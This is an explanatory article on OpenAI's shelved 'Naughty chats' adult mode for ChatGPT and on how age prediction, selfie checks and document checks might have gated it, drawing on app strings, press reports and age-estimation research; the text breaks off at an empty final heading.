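# Age verification for ChatGPT's "Naughty chats" mode

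## ChatGPT's planned adult mode and the ways a website can check age

"Naughty chats" is a setting that OpenAI prepared for ChatGPT, its chatbot, but never released. It would have let users aged 18 or over ask for "spicier, adult-themed language". Android Authority, a technology site, found the setting's name and description in the files of ChatGPT's Android app and revealed it on 26 February 2026 in *ChatGPT's 'Naughty chats' toggle is the first step towards its pornification* (2026). The setting appears to have been the switch for a wider plan to allow erotic text for adults, which OpenAI and the press called "adult mode". OpenAI put that plan on hold indefinitely in late March 2026, after objections from staff, advisers and investors. In early September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in a Brazilian newspaper, still gave no launch date,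 and ChatGPT still restricted requests for erotica.

OpenAI kept the age checks. Since August 2026, it has given a restricted version of the chatbot to anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 or whom its software estimates to be under 18, according to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. Adult mode would have relied on the same sorting of users, but mistakes would have had more serious consequences.

### Where the plan came from

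On 8 May 2024 OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) lists a rule against responding with NSFW ("not safe for work") content, but OpenAI wrote in the full draft that it was exploring whether it could responsibly provide "the ability to generate NSFW content in age-appropriate contexts". It counted profanity, extreme gore and erotica as NSFW, according to Michigan Public's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI exploring how to 'responsibly' make AI erotica*, a report by the US broadcaster NPR. In one example from the draft, a user asks for a steamy story set on a train and the model declines. Joanne Jang, who helped write the document, told NPR that perhaps the model should be able to write such a story as a form of creative expression.

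Jang ruled out deepfakes, meaning fabricated sexual images of real people, but said that whether OpenAI might one day allow pornography "depends on your definition of porn". A day after the draft appeared, a company spokesperson told Quartz that OpenAI had "no intention to create AI-generated pornography".

A revised Model Spec followed in February 2025, but accounts differ slightly on how much it allowed. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, reported that the new guidelines permitted written erotica in appropriate contexts. But according to a passage that a user copied into the OpenAI developer forum thread *OpenAI updated model spec today are we getting NSFW ChatGPT?*, the company was still "exploring" how to allow erotica and gore, after many users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode". Either way, permission depended on the context being "age-appropriate",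 and OpenAI had not yet explained how it would know a user's age.

OpenAI gave a partial answer on 16 September 2025, a few weeks after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company over ChatGPT's part in his death. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described three conflicting principles: privacy, freedom and the protection of teenagers. The company would give adults as much freedom as it could without causing harm, an approach Altman said it described internally as "Treat our adult users like adults". For teenagers, it would put safety ahead of privacy and freedom.

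Altman wrote, for example, that ChatGPT should not flirt much by default, but should flirt with an adult who asks for it and refuse a teenager who does. The reply would therefore depend on OpenAI's judgement of the user's age, so the company was building software to estimate age from the way people use ChatGPT. Where there was doubt, Altman wrote, OpenAI would "default to the under-18 experience". In some cases or countries it might also ask for an identity document, which he called a worthwhile privacy compromise for adults.

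The plan became famous four weeks later, on 14 October 2025, when Altman wrote on X that in December, "as we roll out age-gating more fully", ChatGPT would allow more, "like erotica for verified adults". The timing annoyed legislators in California. Less than 24 hours earlier, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a bill requiring safeguards for minors on companion chatbots, as the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan pointed out in *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025). Altman said OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution over mental health, which made it worse for the many users who had no such problems. In a passage quoted in MediaPost's *OpenAI Moves Into Erotica, Behind Age-Gated ChatGPT*, he wrote that the company now had "new tools" and could relax the restrictions in most cases.

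Altman had taken a different tone in an August podcast, where he said he was proud that OpenAI resisted short-term temptations and named a "sex bot avatar" as one, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (2025). On 15 October, as criticism mounted, he posted again, writing that erotica was "just one example" of more freedom for adults and comparing the policy to the age limits on R-rated films. The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Scrambles to Clear Up His ChatGPT Porn Post* quotes the post. He also told a user on X that ChatGPT would not turn to adult material unless asked, and Android Authority later found the same condition in the app's text.

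The film comparison leaves out the difficulty of checking age online, where a company sees an account and can't look at the customer as a cinema cashier can. The businessman Mark Cuban raised this objection in a post that Quiroz-Gutierrez quoted, writing, "I don't see how OpenAI can age gate successfully enough".

The October post also did not explain what would make an adult "verified". OpenAI told Nolan that it would default to the under-18 version whenever it could not confidently confirm a user's age, and that adults would have ways to prove their age and unlock adult capabilities. That could mean that every adult who wanted erotica would have to show their face or a document. It could also mean that only adults whose age the software could not confidently estimate would have to, and that everyone else would count as verified because a model had estimated that they were over 18. The second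 arrangement would be far more convenient for users but a much weaker barrier.

### From the promise to the hold

Age checking was the stated condition for launch. In December 2025 Fidji Simo, OpenAI's CEO of applications, told reporters that the company would first test how well its software could tell teenagers from adults, according to BGR's *OpenAI's 'Code Red' Week*. The explanation for the next delay had nothing to do with age. In March a spokesperson said that OpenAI wanted to concentrate on work that mattered to more users, such as gains in intelligence and personality, as Engadget reported in *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'*. The dates run as follows:

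- 14 October 2025: Altman promises erotica for "verified adults" from December.
- 12 December 2025: Storyboard18's *OpenAI to launch ChatGPT ‘adult mode’ in early 2026* (2025) relays Simo's new target, the first quarter of 2026.
- January 2026: OpenAI begins rolling out age prediction in ChatGPT, by Engadget's account.
- 26 February 2026: Android Authority publishes the app's text for "Naughty chats".
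- 9 March 2026: Android Authority's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026) covers a second delay, this time with no new date.
- 26 March 2026: OpenAI says that adult mode is on hold indefinitely, according to AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026).

### Four ways to check age

Age assurance means any method of establishing a user's age or age group. Websites have four basic methods, which differ mainly in how much they require of the user and how hard they are to fool.

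The oldest way to check age is to ask for a birth date. The user types a date or ticks a box, and the website does not verify the answer. A child can pick an earlier year, which is why the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025), concluded that a tick-box "won't do" for chatbots. A stated age under 18 is still useful, because an adult has little reason to pose as a 15-year-old. OpenAI puts users who say they are 13 to 17 in the teen version on that basis alone, but it does not accept a stated age of 30 as proof that a user is an adult.

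The second method, age prediction, infers age from how someone uses their account. The signals for ChatGPT are the topics a user often discusses, the hours of use, the pattern and frequency of use, and the age of the account, according to a summary of OpenAI's support page in IT之家's *OpenAI为ChatGPT新增自动年龄检测，未满18岁用户将自动开启青少年模式* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. The resulting estimate of whether the user is at least 18 can override the birth date on the account. It can be wrong because behaviour is only indirect evidence of age. A teacher who spends the evening on algebra exercises may look like a pupil, and a 17-year-old who asks about tax and rent may look like an adult.

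Facial age estimation uses software to estimate a user's age from a selfie, without needing to identify the person. There is often a liveness check too, which tests that the camera sees a real person present at that moment and not a photo, mask or video. The estimate is good enough to tell a 10-year-old from a 40-year-old, but people of the same age can look years apart, so it is poor at telling a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old, which is the distinction an 18+ setting needs. A website can allow for this by passing only people who look well over 18, but then it turns away many young adults.

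Checking an identity document is the strictest method. The user photographs a passport or driving licence, usually with a selfie so that software can compare the two faces, and the website gets a date of birth that a government has recorded. But a teenager may borrow or forge a document, some adults have none, and many who have one will not want to attach their legal name to an interest in erotica. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights judged documents and biometric checks more reliable than the alternatives, but warned that both require users to give the platform a great deal of sensitive information.

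OpenAI offers both face checks and document checks as "age verification", according to IT之家's summary of its support page. In stricter usage, only the document check is verification, because it uses a reliable record of the user's birth date, while judging age from a face is age estimation. OpenAI uses outside companies for both. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights named the contractor as Yoti in October 2025. By February 2026 Android Authority was naming Persona, as did IT之家 in October.

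ChatGPT now applies the simpler methods to everyone and the more demanding ones only to people who object to the result. An adult whom OpenAI has wrongly treated as a teenager can ask for a check, and Persona then requests a live selfie or an identity document. If Persona confirms that the user is 18 or over, OpenAI lifts the restrictions. Most adults therefore don't have to show a face or a passport, but for most users the decision depends on the age prediction alone.

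### Two kinds of mistake

An age check can mistake a minor for an adult, which is called a false acceptance, or an adult for a minor, which is called a false rejection. For a setting like "Naughty chats", a false acceptance lets a minor get sexual text. A false rejection blocks an adult from getting it, or requires them to hand over a selfie or a document first.

In a made-up example, a website has ten users, six adults and four minors. Software gives each user a score from 0 to 100 for how much the account looks like an adult's. The adults score 98, 92, 88, 75, 65 and 45, and the minors score 80, 60, 40 and 20. The website must choose a cut-off and treat everyone at or above it as an adult.

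| Cut-off | False acceptances (of 4 minors) | False rejections (of 6 adults) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 1 |
| 70 | 1 | 2 |
| 85 | 0 | 3 |

Raising the cut-off from 50 to 85 shuts out both minors who had got through, but also two more adults. The two groups' scores overlap. One minor scores 80 and three adults score lower, so any cut-off high enough to stop that minor also stops those adults. To let in fewer minors and also shut out fewer adults, the website needs better evidence that moves the two groups' scores further apart.

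OpenAI defaults to the under-18 version when in doubt, which means it sets a high cut-off for treating a user as an adult and would rather restrict an adult by mistake than admit a minor. It is hard to tell how high the cut-off is in practice from the error rates reported in the press. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reported that the system took minors for adults in roughly 12 percent of cases and that ChatGPT had 100 million underage users a week. If the rate held across all of them, about 12 million minors a week would be classed as adults. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gave a less specific error rate of about 10 percent. That figure combines both kinds of error, so it is little help in judging how well the system keeps minors out. The errors could be almost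 entirely adults placed in the teen version, or they could include millions of minors classed as adults.

The appeal to Persona corrects only one of the two mistakes. An adult who is put in the teen version will eventually notice the restrictions and has a reason to appeal. A 16-year-old whom the software classifies as an adult has no reason to appeal, so nobody asks that user for a selfie or a document, and better checks at the appeal stage would not change that. OpenAI could catch such users only by asking everyone who wanted the adult setting for evidence of age, including those the software had already classified as over 18.

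## What the app code said about age, and what reporters inferred

The main evidence about how OpenAI would have checked age for "Naughty chats" is three lines of text in the ChatGPT app. These lines could mean that everyone who wants the setting must show their face or a document, or that most adults would not have to show anything. Many reports described the check in far more detail than the text supports.

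### What an app teardown can show

An Android app comes as a package of files called an APK, which anyone with the right tools can open. The package includes strings, the pieces of text that the app can display. In an app teardown, someone opens the package and looks for text or code for unreleased features. Companies often ship this material early so that they can later switch a feature on without waiting for everyone to update. Android Authority printed a plus sign before each of the three strings, which usually marks a line added since an earlier version.

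A string is good evidence that somebody at the company wrote those words and put them in a published app, but much weaker evidence of how a feature works. You can't tell from the text alone which screen it belongs to, which users would see it or what would happen after they tapped the switch. ChatGPT also runs largely on OpenAI's servers, and the rules that decide whether an account counts as adult could be stored there, where someone examining the phone app couldn't see them. The company may also drop the feature, and Android Authority warned in its article that features found this way may never reach the public.

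OpenAI did not advertise the addition. *ChatGPT 1.2026.055* (2026), a page on the Android app archive APKMirror, lists six builds of that version, dated 26 February to 3 March 2026. The release notes mention only "Minor Fixes and Improvements".

### The three strings

The first string is the name, "Naughty chats". None of the three strings contains the words "adult mode" or "erotica". Nor do they contain "mode Citron", which OECD's *OpenAI Halts Launch of Explicit Content Chatbot Amid Risk Concerns* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, gives as the project's internal name. The link between this setting and adult mode is therefore an inference, which Android Authority made on 9 March when it described the setting as part of the coming adult mode. The inference is safe because the text turned up in the quarter in which OpenAI had said it would launch adult mode, and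 it describes much the same thing.

The second string says the setting would let ChatGPT use "spicier, adult-themed language", but only "when you ask", the condition Altman had already set. The mention of language also fits what OpenAI later told the Wall Street Journal. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, a spokesperson described the planned release as smut rather than pornography, and it would have been limited to text.

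The same string restricts the setting to "users 18+ only" without specifying how OpenAI would check age. The wording is consistent with any method, from a typed birth date to a passport check.

Only the third string mentions a check: some settings "require age verification" to keep ChatGPT "appropriate for everyone". "Naughty chats" isn't named, but an 18+ setting is presumably among them. The wording fits two readings. The line could be small print beneath the switch, visible to anyone who opens the menu, in which case every user would have to verify their age. Or it could be a message for people whose accounts OpenAI has already placed in the under-18 version, shown when they try to turn the setting on, to explain why they can't.

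None of the strings names a method or a company, and none mentions a selfie or an identity document.

### How a guess became a description

Android Authority wrote that there were "no direct clues" to how ages would be verified, but "a good chance" that the setting would use age prediction. It then described the existing appeal procedure, in which users submit a selfie to Persona.

The guess was sensible, because OpenAI had little reason to build a separate system for one switch. The company had begun rolling out age prediction five weeks earlier, and Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026) linked the rollout to its preparations for adult content. In January, TestingCatalog, a site that follows unreleased software features, had reported that ChatGPT's settings already contained a "Verify age" procedure with a Persona selfie.

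But in OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the selfie procedure that Android Authority drew on is for users "incorrectly placed in the under-18 experience". OpenAI did not present it as a requirement for using any particular setting.

Within a day, another report presented Android Authority's "good chance" as fact. On 27 February, *ChatGPT’s adult mode to be called “Naughty Chats”* (Çıtak, 2026) described age prediction and the Persona selfie, then stated, "This process is required to access the adult-themed features."

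TechBriefly, another technology site, went further and cited the code as its authority. "The code confirms that age verification would be mandatory," it wrote, before turning immediately to age prediction and Persona. Read plainly, the third string more or less supports the quoted sentence. Nothing in the strings supports what follows it, but a reader would reasonably assume that it also came from the code. TechBriefly's article may also have been based on secondhand coverage. It identifies Ziff Davis, which is suing OpenAI, as the parent company of both Android Authority and PCMag, and the note looks like a disclosure carried over from PCMag's own coverage.

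Both articles also stated incorrectly that users not verified as adults must send a selfie. According to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, people can keep using the teen version without verifying anything.

Some of the confusion comes from journalists using "verification" for different things. Engadget's report on the Wall Street Journal's findings used "age verification technology" for the software that estimates age from behaviour. TechBriefly wrote that the same software looks at account age and usage patterns "to verify a user's adulthood". If verification means this, an account could satisfy the third string without its owner doing anything.

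### Two designs that fit the text

In one possible design, the prediction gate, any account that OpenAI already treats as adult can turn the setting on, and only users the software has classified as under 18 need a selfie or document check. The alternative is a universal check, which every user must pass before turning the setting on.

The best argument for a universal check is how OpenAI uses the word "verify". In ChatGPT's settings, "Verify age" opens the Persona check. The help page, which is more recent than the strings, distinguishes accounts "already identified as 18 or older" from accounts "with an already verified age". If the word has the same meaning in the third string, the setting requires more than an estimate that the user is an adult.

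Altman's promise of "erotica for verified adults" also supports this reading, but more weakly, because he did not define "verified adults". Some readers took it to mean a check for everyone. Three months before anyone had seen the strings, the security software company Malwarebytes published a blog post titled *The price of ChatGPT's erotic chat? $20/month and your identity* (2025).

OpenAI's more careful statements favour the prediction gate. *Building towards age prediction* (2025) promised adults ways "to prove their age to unlock adult capabilities" when OpenAI was "not confident about someone's age" and had therefore applied the under-18 version. Without that condition, the promise could describe a universal check. The company repeated the condition a month later when Nolan asked about the erotica plan, so that condition is the nearest thing to a direct answer on how adult mode would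 work.

The timetable also suggests that OpenAI did not plan to make every user of adult mode show their face or a passport. OpenAI was holding the mode back until its age prediction model proved effective, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s adult mode is coming* called the model a "gatekeeper". OpenAI needed a good model anyway to protect teenagers in ordinary conversations, but it would have had little reason to delay adult mode for the model if it planned to check every user's face or passport.

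Warnings from OpenAI staff also suggest that the age estimate alone would have been enough to let some users in. Summarising the Wall Street Journal in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI*, Keegan reports that staff thought age estimation was imperfect and so likely to let minors into adult mode. The Decoder drew the same conclusion from the 12 percent error rate in *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The warning would make less sense if every user had to pass a Persona check, because a misclassified 16-year-old would still face that check. According to Engadget, OpenAI replied that its algorithm performed to industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof. If OpenAI had planned a second check for everyone, it could have answered the criticism by saying so, but Engadget's account includes no such answer.

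The prediction gate is therefore the more likely design, though the evidence for it is indirect and the most literal reading of the third string goes against it. OpenAI could also combine the two designs, using a universal check where the law requires one and a prediction gate elsewhere. Altman had written that the company might ask for an identity document "in some cases or countries", which would allow for this. The same line about settings that "require age verification" could be used in both places.

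The help page now hides the "Verify age" option from accounts that OpenAI already identifies as adult, so a universal check would mean opening the option to them. But IT Brief New Zealand reported that users could choose to verify in advance while age prediction was rolling out, so OpenAI could probably have required everyone to verify if it had wanted to.

### What each design would cost

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose that 100 minors and 100 adults want the setting, and the software mistakes 12 of the minors for adults, in line with the reported rate. The other error rates are invented. The software mistakes 10 of the adults for minors, and the selfie or document check gets 5 percent of people in each group wrong. Suppose also that everyone who is asked for a check attempts it.

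| Design | Minors who get in | Adults who must show a face or document | Adults still shut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction gate | about 16 | 10 | fewer than 1 |
| Universal check | 5 | 100 | 5 |

With the prediction gate, 12 minors get in without a check, and about 4 of the other 88 pass the check. A universal check stops nearly all of those 12, but it also requires 90 more adults to show a face or a document, and a few of them fail. The real numbers would differ. Many teenagers would never attempt a check, which would lower the number of minors admitted under either design, but the prediction gate would still admit the 12 who don't have to take one.

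The table also leaves out adults who would give up the setting rather than take a selfie, and there would be some under either design. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults stuck in the teen version who considered the way out an invasion of their privacy. A universal check would impose that choice on every adult who wants the setting, while a prediction gate would impose it only on those the software has misjudged.

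The privacy objection to a universal check is that it ties a person's identity to an interest in sexual text. Defenders of online checks often compare them to showing a licence at a bar. Malwarebytes argued that online verification scans the licence and builds a lasting record of what the customer drinks, which a cashier doesn't do. That overstates what happens under OpenAI's arrangement. OpenAI says that Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days, and that OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. But OpenAI would still hold an account with a confirmed age and the setting turned on, along with the conversations that followed.

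A prediction gate lets most adults skip the camera check, but software keeps estimating their age from how they use ChatGPT. According to the help page, an updated prediction may move an adult's account into the teen version. That person would then presumably lose "Naughty chats" until they passed a check. OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once its owner has verified their age, so an adult who dislikes having software guess their age from their habits might prefer to show a passport once.

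## Predicting age from how an account is used

On 20 January 2026, OpenAI began using software to estimate which people on ChatGPT's consumer plans were under 18. If "Naughty chats" had launched with a prediction gate, the more likely of the two possible designs, this estimate would have been the only age check most users faced.

### From an account's history to an age category

Apart from the birth date the user typed in, the software has only indirect evidence of age: how long the account has existed, when and how it is used, and the general topics discussed. OpenAI's January announcement did not list topics, but its current help page does.

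Each signal narrows the user's possible age a little. An account that is quiet on weekday mornings in term time and busy after four o'clock may belong to a pupil or a shop worker. The age of an account can set a lower limit on the user's age. ChatGPT's minimum age is 13, so anyone who followed that rule and opened an account three years ago should now be at least 16, but could still be under 18.

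The process that OpenAI describes runs roughly as follows:

1. The user gives a birth date. Anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 goes into the teen version, whatever the other signals suggest.
2. For other users, the model combines the signals and estimates whether the account belongs to someone under 18.
3. If the estimate points to a minor, OpenAI applies the teen version. It says it also defaults to "a safer experience" when it is not confident or has incomplete information.
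4. The estimate can change as the account's history grows. When a new estimate moves an adult account into the teen version, the owner gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. An account can also move out of the teen version if OpenAI later determines that the user is an adult.
5. Once a user has verified their age through Persona, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account.

Estimating age repeatedly has advantages over checking it once. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026), a review of the field, notes that software that runs continuously can detect a child using an account that an older person created. A relative helping a child evade the check would also find it harder to fake months of activity than to sit in front of a camera for a minute.

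But OpenAI gives up this advantage once a user verifies their age. If a father verifies his age and then lets his 14-year-old use the account, no later estimate will detect the change.

### A score and a cut-off

OpenAI has not described how the model works, but software that sorts accounts into two groups usually calculates a number first. In the simplest design, each signal raises or lowers a total by an amount learned from accounts whose owners' ages the company already knows. A formula converts the total into a probability that the user is an adult, and the company compares that probability with its cut-off.

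The right cut-off depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other. If *p* is the probability that a user is an adult, and treating a minor as an adult does *k* times as much harm as treating an adult as a minor, then the adult version has an expected harm of *k* × (1 − *p*) and the teen version has an expected harm of *p*. The adult version is therefore better only if *p* is above *k* / (*k* + 1). That puts the cut-off at 50 percent if the two mistakes are equally bad, 90 percent if treating a minor as an adult is nine times as bad, and 99 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

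OpenAI's promise to choose the teen version when it is "not confident" is compatible with any of the stricter cut-offs. An account with a 92 percent chance of belonging to an adult would pass a 90 percent cut-off but fail a 99 percent one, and a company could reasonably call either policy cautious.

The harm of a false acceptance also depends on what the adult version contains. Giving a 16-year-old slightly franker answers about history homework does little harm, but providing erotica on request is more serious. OpenAI could therefore have used two cut-offs for the same score, a moderate one for ordinary conversation and a higher one for "Naughty chats". Users who scored between the two would have had the normal adult chatbot but would have needed a selfie or document check to use "Naughty chats". OpenAI has published nothing that suggests or rules out such a plan.

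OpenAI has not published the cut-off or the error rates. When the teen version launched in August, Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* quoted Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, complaining that there was no published data on either kind of mistake. OpenAI's announcement and help page also leave out how much weight each signal carries, how much history the model needs and how often it makes a new estimate.

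It is also unknown where OpenAI gets the true ages it needs to train and test the model. Birth dates typed in by users are plentiful but wrong for the accounts that matter most, those of minors posing as adults. Ages confirmed by Persona are more reliable, but they probably come mostly from adults who objected to the teen version, who are not typical users. *Part E Age Inference* (2025), a report from the Australian government-funded Age Assurance Technology Trial, found that age inference is most accurate when it draws on "well-labelled behavioural signals". For a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, reliable age labels may be harder to get than data on behaviour.

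### What text gives away about age

Researchers have published little on predicting age from chatbot users' hours and habits, but they have tested how well the conversation itself predicts it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied the problem closest to OpenAI's in *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*. They built 8,328 Chinese dialogues in which users seek either emotional support or help with studying. In the 1,665 dialogues held back for the final test, half the speakers were minors and none stated an age directly. The researchers deliberately made the adults hard to distinguish from minors, using cases such as university students and people preparing for professional exams.

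The best system from Zhang and colleagues uses a language model that must quote the dialogue it bases its decision on. It must also attribute each clue to the right person, so that a mother who mentions her son's exams isn't mistaken for a pupil. The researchers reported precision, the share of flagged speakers who really were minors, and recall, the share of minors whom the system flagged. Because the test set was half minors and half adults, those figures are enough to calculate how often the system wrongly flagged adults and how often it missed minors.

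| System tested | Minors missed | Adults flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | about 10% | about 6% |
| Full system without similar past cases and clues about timing | about 8% | about 14% |
| The same language model with a plain prompt | about 12% | about 18% |
| A safety classifier retrained for the task | about 47% | about 6% |

The full system caught more minors than the plain prompt and flagged fewer adults, so better engineering helps. Removing some of the system's context made it catch slightly more minors but more than doubled the share of adults it flagged. The retrained safety classifier flagged about as few adults as the full system, but it missed nearly half the minors.

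OpenAI might get worse results than these, because a language model wrote the dialogues, and real teenagers write less tidily and sometimes try to hide their age. But it might also do better, because it has months of history for many accounts, while Zhang and colleagues judged each speaker from a single conversation. Unlike OpenAI's system, theirs classed the speaker as an adult when a dialogue contained too little evidence, although they stressed that this did not verify adulthood.

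People find the task hard too. Zhang and colleagues gave 50 adults aged 20 to 30 a set of 40 dialogues, chosen to include many difficult ones. The readers were right 73 percent of the time on average, but on the five dialogues the researchers had classed as borderline they were right 55 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

Part of the reason is that language changes gradually with age. Tang (2025), in *Aged to Perfection*, trained software on transcripts of everyday British conversation to sort speakers into five age bands. The best version was right 73 percent of the time, while always guessing the most common band would have been right about 40 percent of the time. The words that separated the bands included "mummy" and "chocolate" for young children, "mate" and frequent swearing for young adults, and "lovely" for the over-55s. Most mistakes were between neighbouring bands,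 and there was no clear break between teenagers and young adults. Tang's teenage band ran from 13 to 19, so the software did not separate 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds.

Writing style can also mislead models about age. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six language models to match three handwritten exam answers about happiness to their writers, who were 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old had written stiffly and carefully, as pupils often do for a teacher. DeepSeek V4 attributed the teenager's answer to an adult in 90 percent of trials, and two other models did so in 81 percent. Claude Fable 5 did so in only 8 percent.

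A better model may not be enough, because even the best one did poorly on a harder version of the task. When Lee asked the models to estimate the writer's age without offering any choices, Claude Fable 5 came within three years, or gave a range that included 17, in only 26 percent of trials. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best result, at 33 percent. Three texts on one topic can't establish how often this happens, and Lee chose them because they ran against the stereotype. But teenagers use ChatGPT for schoolwork, which is where they are most likely to write this way.

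Lee also found that for five of the six models, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when the model was wrong. A cut-off is useful only if users with higher scores are more likely to be adults. OpenAI presumably trains its age model on many accounts rather than asking a chatbot how sure it is, but without published test results, nobody outside the company can tell how well its scores meet this condition.

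### Why 16 to 19 is the hardest range

A person's legal status changes on their eighteenth birthday, but little else does. In the final year of school, 17- and 18-year-olds sit in the same classrooms, do the same homework and stay up equally late. A year later, some are at university and some have jobs, and a 17-year-old apprentice may have a more adult routine than a 19-year-old student. There is no reason to expect any of OpenAI's signals, except the stated birth date, to change abruptly at 18.

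*Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* similarly reports that behaviour often can't distinguish 15-year-olds from 16-year-olds. Its reviewers rated the method's level of assurance as low and found no clear data on how well it works. Software that estimates age more directly has a similar weakness. The Australian trial found a "grey zone" of two to three years on either side of an age limit, according to Biometric Update, a trade publication. For an 18+ setting, that would cover everyone from about 15 to 21.

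The Australian trial was nonetheless more positive about inferring age from behaviour, which it called viable and effective in a variety of uses. Both verdicts can be right, because a method can be useful for telling children from middle-aged adults but do badly with people close to 18. An overall accuracy figure hides this weakness because most of ChatGPT's adult users are well over 18.

Evidence from services that already rely on such software is less encouraging. In its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), the UK communications regulator Ofcom wrote that its analysis of social media companies reinforced its "serious doubts" about some models of this kind. It concluded that in some cases the companies' systems may have failed to identify large numbers of children. Ofcom wants services to replace or supplement the method unless they can show with reliable evidence that it is highly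 effective. Its findings don't cover ChatGPT, but OpenAI has published no such evidence.

### The 12 percent figure

The only specific error rate for OpenAI's model comes from the Wall Street Journal, which reported in March 2026 that the model mistook about 12 percent of minors for adults. That is about 12 million of the estimated 100 million minors who use ChatGPT each week.

Outlets that relayed the report differ on when the errors occurred. Engadget wrote "at one point" and The Decoder "at times", while NDTV's *'Adult Mode' On ChatGPT Delayed Amid Concerns Over Suicide Cases* placed them "at one stage during testing". Tangermann, in *Details Emerge About OpenAI’s “Adult Mode”*, attributed the figure to inside sources and wrote as though the problem were continuing.

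The date of the 12 percent figure matters because the model was changing. It was still in early testing in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT plans to launch adult mode in early 2026*, and OpenAI said in January that it would use what it learned from the rollout to improve accuracy. If the figure came from an autumn prototype, the released model may have been considerably better. If it came from live accounts in February, it fairly describes the model that would have controlled access to adult mode at a spring launch. NDTV's wording suggests that the figure came from a test, but it is unclear whether the test took place before the rollout.

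The reports also don't describe the accounts on which OpenAI measured the error, including their owners' ages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 million of the minors are under 16 and 40 million are 16 or 17. If the model misses 4 percent of the younger group and 24 percent of the older one, it misses 2.4 million minors under 16 and 9.6 million who are 16 or 17, which is 12 percent overall. The model could also have the same average error while missing far more 13-year-olds, which most people would consider worse.

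It also matters whether the test included teenagers who had given their real age, because OpenAI puts them in the teen version whatever the model estimates. If half of the 100 million minors lied about their age and the model misses 12 percent of those 50 million, 6 million get through, which is half the usual estimate of 12 million. But if 12 percent is the error rate for the whole process, including honest teenagers, then 12 million get through, all of them minors who lied, and the model misses 24 percent of that group.

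The count of minors is uncertain. NDTV reported that the 100 million figure came from internal estimates. OpenAI could only estimate the number, because a count of birth dates misses minors who claim to be adults.

The reports don't give the cut-off or the share of adults the model flagged, and without both it is impossible to tell how good the model was. The plain prompt in Zhang and colleagues' test also missed about 12 percent of minors, and it flagged 18 percent of adults. A model that missed 12 percent of minors and flagged 2 percent of adults would be much more useful, and its owner would have room to tighten the cut-off.

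OpenAI did not dispute the figure in any of these accounts. It replied that the algorithm performed to industry standards, which is weak reassurance given what Ofcom and the academic reviewers found about the industry. Publishing a newer error rate would have been a much better answer.

### Teenagers who register as adults

Seven months after the rollout, the Youth AI Safety Institute, a group linked to Common Sense Media, tried to trigger the age-prediction model. According to its test report, *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds and then behaved like young adolescents. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 different prompts in more than 160 chats, both during and after school hours. They asked about puberty, locker combinations, summer camps and middle-school coursework, and in some chats they said that they were 13.

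OpenAI never moved the accounts into the teen version or asked for an age check, even though ChatGPT correctly gave the user's age as 13 in some replies, based on what the testers had written. One possible explanation is that the age model, which sorts accounts, never gets the sentence in which a child states an age. OpenAI lists "general topics" among its signals, which may mean that the model gets only a summary such as "school" or "health".

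Another possibility is that seven days were too short. Age prediction needs an account history, and OpenAI may wait for more of it before overriding a stated birth date. Waiting would be a defensible way to avoid treating adults as minors, but it fits badly with the promise to choose the safer version when information is incomplete. A week of history, nearly all of it about middle school, is surely reason to doubt that the user is an adult.

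Waiting would also create an easy way around the model. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* warns that people may open short-lived accounts and abandon them before the software has enough data to work. A 15-year-old whom OpenAI moved into the teen version could open another account with a new email address and a false birth date.

The test used too few accounts, all in the San Francisco Bay Area, to estimate an error rate, and adults posing as 13-year-olds may differ from real 13-year-olds in ways the software detects. But it does show that a user can state their age about as clearly as possible without any effect within a week.

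This would have been a more serious weakness for "Naughty chats" than any fault in the teen version. The Youth AI Safety Institute strongly criticized that version and rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for under-18s, but it found that ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay on teen accounts both before and after the August launch. The sexual content rules seem to work fairly well once OpenAI has correctly identified a user as a teenager. But if age prediction had controlled access to "Naughty chats", the test accounts registered to 19-year-olds would have been treated as adult accounts and offered the setting.

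### Adults in the teen version

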